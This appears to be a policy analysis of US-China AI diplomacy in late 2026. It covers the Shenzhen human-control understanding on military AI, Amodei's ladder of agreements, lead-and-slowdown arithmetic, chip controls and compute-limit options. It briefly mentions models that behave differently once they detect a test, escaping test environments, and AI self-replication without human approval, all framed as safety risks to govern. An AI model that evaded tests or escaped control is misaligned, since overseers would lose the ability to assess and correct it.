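On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as upcoming. It added that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met two days later. Neither Xinhua's accounts of the meeting nor Reuters' report of what Bessent said afterward mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the presidents' conversation may have counted as the exchange.

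American specialists had not expected much more. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported on a Brookings Institution event in October. Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped the November meeting would make the dialogue regular and give the two sides a way to discuss cross-border incidents. Chan suggested starting with selective sharing, perhaps only of public information, and thought Beijing's official approval mattered even if the talks began small.

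### Humans and military decisions

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He described the agreement's scope in two ways in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One description covered "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target. The other was limited to "major" military actions and operations, so an army could let drones choose their own targets without breaking the agreement.

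The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but military decisions are not mentioned. According to Xinhua's longer Korean-language report, Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence, and both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. That report does not mention military AI either. In 2024, by contrast, both governments included the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons in their accounts. The 2026 promise covers more kinds of decision than the Lima understanding, but only one party has stated it publicly.

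Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider can see a missile launch but not whether an officer approved it. An officer could also approve every recommendation within a second, and so be technically involved without having time to assess it. The understanding also doesn't limit compute, since either country could comply with any number of chips.

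### Amodei's ladder

For agreements with authoritarian governments, the last step of the pacing plan, Amodei has described a ladder of possibilities:

1. The parties ban narrow, dangerous uses of AI.
2. They share the testing of models before release.
3. They set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The Shenzhen understanding belongs on the first rung, and so would a joint ban on letting AI help terrorists make biological weapons. Such bans are relatively easy because neither government would gain much by breaking them, and both have reason to fear terrorists with better weapons.

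The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is a small step toward the second rung. A government can explain how it tests models without showing anyone a model. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings audience that technical exchanges could improve safety before the two sides accepted binding restraints. Such exchanges might cover how to test a model that behaves differently once it detects a test, or how to build test environments that a model cannot escape.

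Letting the other country test an unreleased model would be much harder. The test would show a rival how far ahead or behind it was, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams often take more risks when they know this.

Only the third rung, a speed limit on self-improvement, comes close to a compute agreement, because inspectors enforcing it would need to know how much of a developer's compute its AI systems were using to design their successors. No public account of the official talks mentions such a limit, but the idea has some support in China. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed several red lines, one of which was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The group included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's most respected computer scientists, but its members could not commit their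 governments.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the two governments are ready for anything like the third rung. At the Brookings event, Lewis rejected arms control as a model for the talks at present, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

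Agreements at every level have two parties, but they differ in how much a party could gain by cheating. That potential gain was also the best guide to how past agreements turned out.

### How much delay the American lead would buy

Without an agreement, Amodei argues, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose the United States is L months ahead. China keeps advancing at the normal speed, while the United States advances at a fraction v of it. The lead then lasts

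L / (1 − v)

months. During each of them the United States gives up (1 − v) months of progress, so it has given up L months in all when China draws level. A six-month lead would pay for a complete stop of six months or for a year at half speed. Going more gently makes the slowdown last longer but does not increase the total delay.

The table applies this to the gap estimates described earlier. All but the last compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States.

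| Estimate | Gap in months | How long half speed could last |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability of the best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | 12–14 months |
| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 | 16–20 months |
| Amodei, the most dangerous hacking abilities, May 2026 | 6–12 | 1–2 years |

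The total delay is the figure in the middle column, so the lead would allow a delay of between three months and a year, at best the low end of what Amodei hopes for. The gap seems to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence, which China Daily cites, put the best Chinese models about 15% behind on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind in October. These percentages can't be converted into months, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score. Unreleased models on either side could make the true gap longer or shorter.

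Amodei's rule may be too strict in one respect, because Chinese developers save time by copying American models. If China advanced at only a fraction f of its normal speed with nothing new to copy, the United States could stop completely for L/f months before losing a lead of L months. If f were one half, a six-month lead would allow a one-year stop.

American developers would also have a good chance of regaining the lead if they lost it. The United States hosts about seven times as much compute as China, and Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". These advantages would matter little if China had built a rapidly self-improving system in the meantime.

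In another respect, the rule is too generous, because no American government would wait until its lead had gone. If it insisted on keeping a three-month lead and believed the lowest estimate in the table, it could not slow down at all. Since nobody knows the size of the gap, a cautious government would plan around the low estimates.

An agreement with China would remove this limit, because both countries could then slow down for as long as each could check that the other was doing the same. The shorter the American lead, the more the United States needs such an agreement. A short lead may also make an agreement easier to reach, as seems to have happened with American and Soviet missiles.

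### Chip controls as leverage and as an obstacle

Some supporters of American chip controls see them as leverage. The remote-access rule of November 2026 could cut off most of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington could then offer to restore access if China accepted limits and inspections.

For this to work, China has to want the chips and the United States has to be willing to provide them. The evidence that China wants them is mixed. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy with a license, and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. Yet black-market prices and ByteDance's spending plans suggest strong demand for Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies seem to want American chips more than their government wants them to rely on those chips.

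There is no sign that Washington is willing to trade away its chip export controls. After Shenzhen, Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips and said that American labs had to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. Many supporters of a slowdown also value the controls because they lengthen that lead, and Amodei has defended them since at least January 2025. Washington cannot trade the controls away without shrinking the lead.

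Opponents say the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. The Commerce Department announced the remote-access restrictions on the Monday of the Shenzhen summit, and they took effect on the day the presidents met. The meeting still went ahead and was warm, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes the meeting left open. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. So chip controls do not prevent talks about AI, but they may still prevent inspections, which require much more trust than talks about general principles.

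China would have little reason to declare its smuggled chips unless the agreement came with some kind of amnesty. Declaring them would give American prosecutors evidence against the people who sold them, and inspectors who traced serial numbers could expose the smuggling routes.

#### Whether China would freeze its disadvantage

Critics of compute agreements also argue that China would never agree to stay so far behind in compute. Whether an agreement would require that depends on what it limits.

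| Rule | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze each country's chips at present levels | Keeps its advantage | Stays at about a seventh of American compute |
| Let both countries' chips grow at the same rate | Keeps its advantage | Stays at about a seventh |
| Set the same maximum size for every training run | Its developers reach the limit first | Its developers can catch up to the limit |
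| Allow both countries the same total | Has to switch off most of its chips, or wait | Can keep building |

The objection is strong against the first two rules. Japan eventually rejected a limit of 60% of American battleship tonnage, and under these rules China would have to accept a limit of about 14% of American compute. The last two rules would suit China much better, but the United States would lose its lead, which Trump has said he wants to keep.

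A compromise might let China's compute grow faster than America's. If American compute grew by 10% a year and China's doubled, China would reach 60% of the American level in about two and a half years. China would need about two million more H100-equivalents in the first year, roughly twice as many as Chinese manufacturers had supplied by the end of 2025. Most would have to come from American companies, which could sell them on condition that inspectors could track each chip. Offering such sales is probably the best way to use chip controls as leverage, but no official on either side has publicly suggested it.

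The claim that China would refuse is an inference, because nobody has publicly proposed a compute limit to China. Chinese officials do object to rules that would lock China into an inferior position. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The Express Tribune reports that in September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called for "a fairer and more equitable" system of global governance.

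The clearest refusals so far have come from the United States. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi did not propose a limit on compute either. His call for human control sounds more cooperative, but it requires no concession from China.

A government also does not always act as one party. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed over chip restrictions before the Shenzhen summit, though Bessent later played this down. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Trump could make a less formal agreement alone, but Chinese negotiators know that a later president could drop it just as easily.

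### Other countries and the United Nations

A few smaller countries could in principle affect the bargaining. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands agreed to supply chips, memory and lithography machines only to countries that accepted inspections, the restrictions would hurt even the United States within a year or two. They are unlikely to try, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, and the Netherlands has usually followed the American lead on exports to China.

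Smaller countries could help more with carrying out an agreement than with reaching one. Countries that host AI clusters, such as Malaysia, could admit inspectors. A neutral country could provide the inspectors, since Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

The UN offers a wider forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. China wants the UN to play the central part in governing AI. The Trump administration rejects this, and Kratsios has condemned any "globalist scheme of control". A UN process cannot produce a compute agreement while the United States, the largest holder of compute, opposes it, however many other countries support it. The scientific panel might still help the US and Chinese governments, because a shared assessment of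 the risks would partly answer Lewis's objection that they lack the data to negotiate.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up much of their time, and the United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
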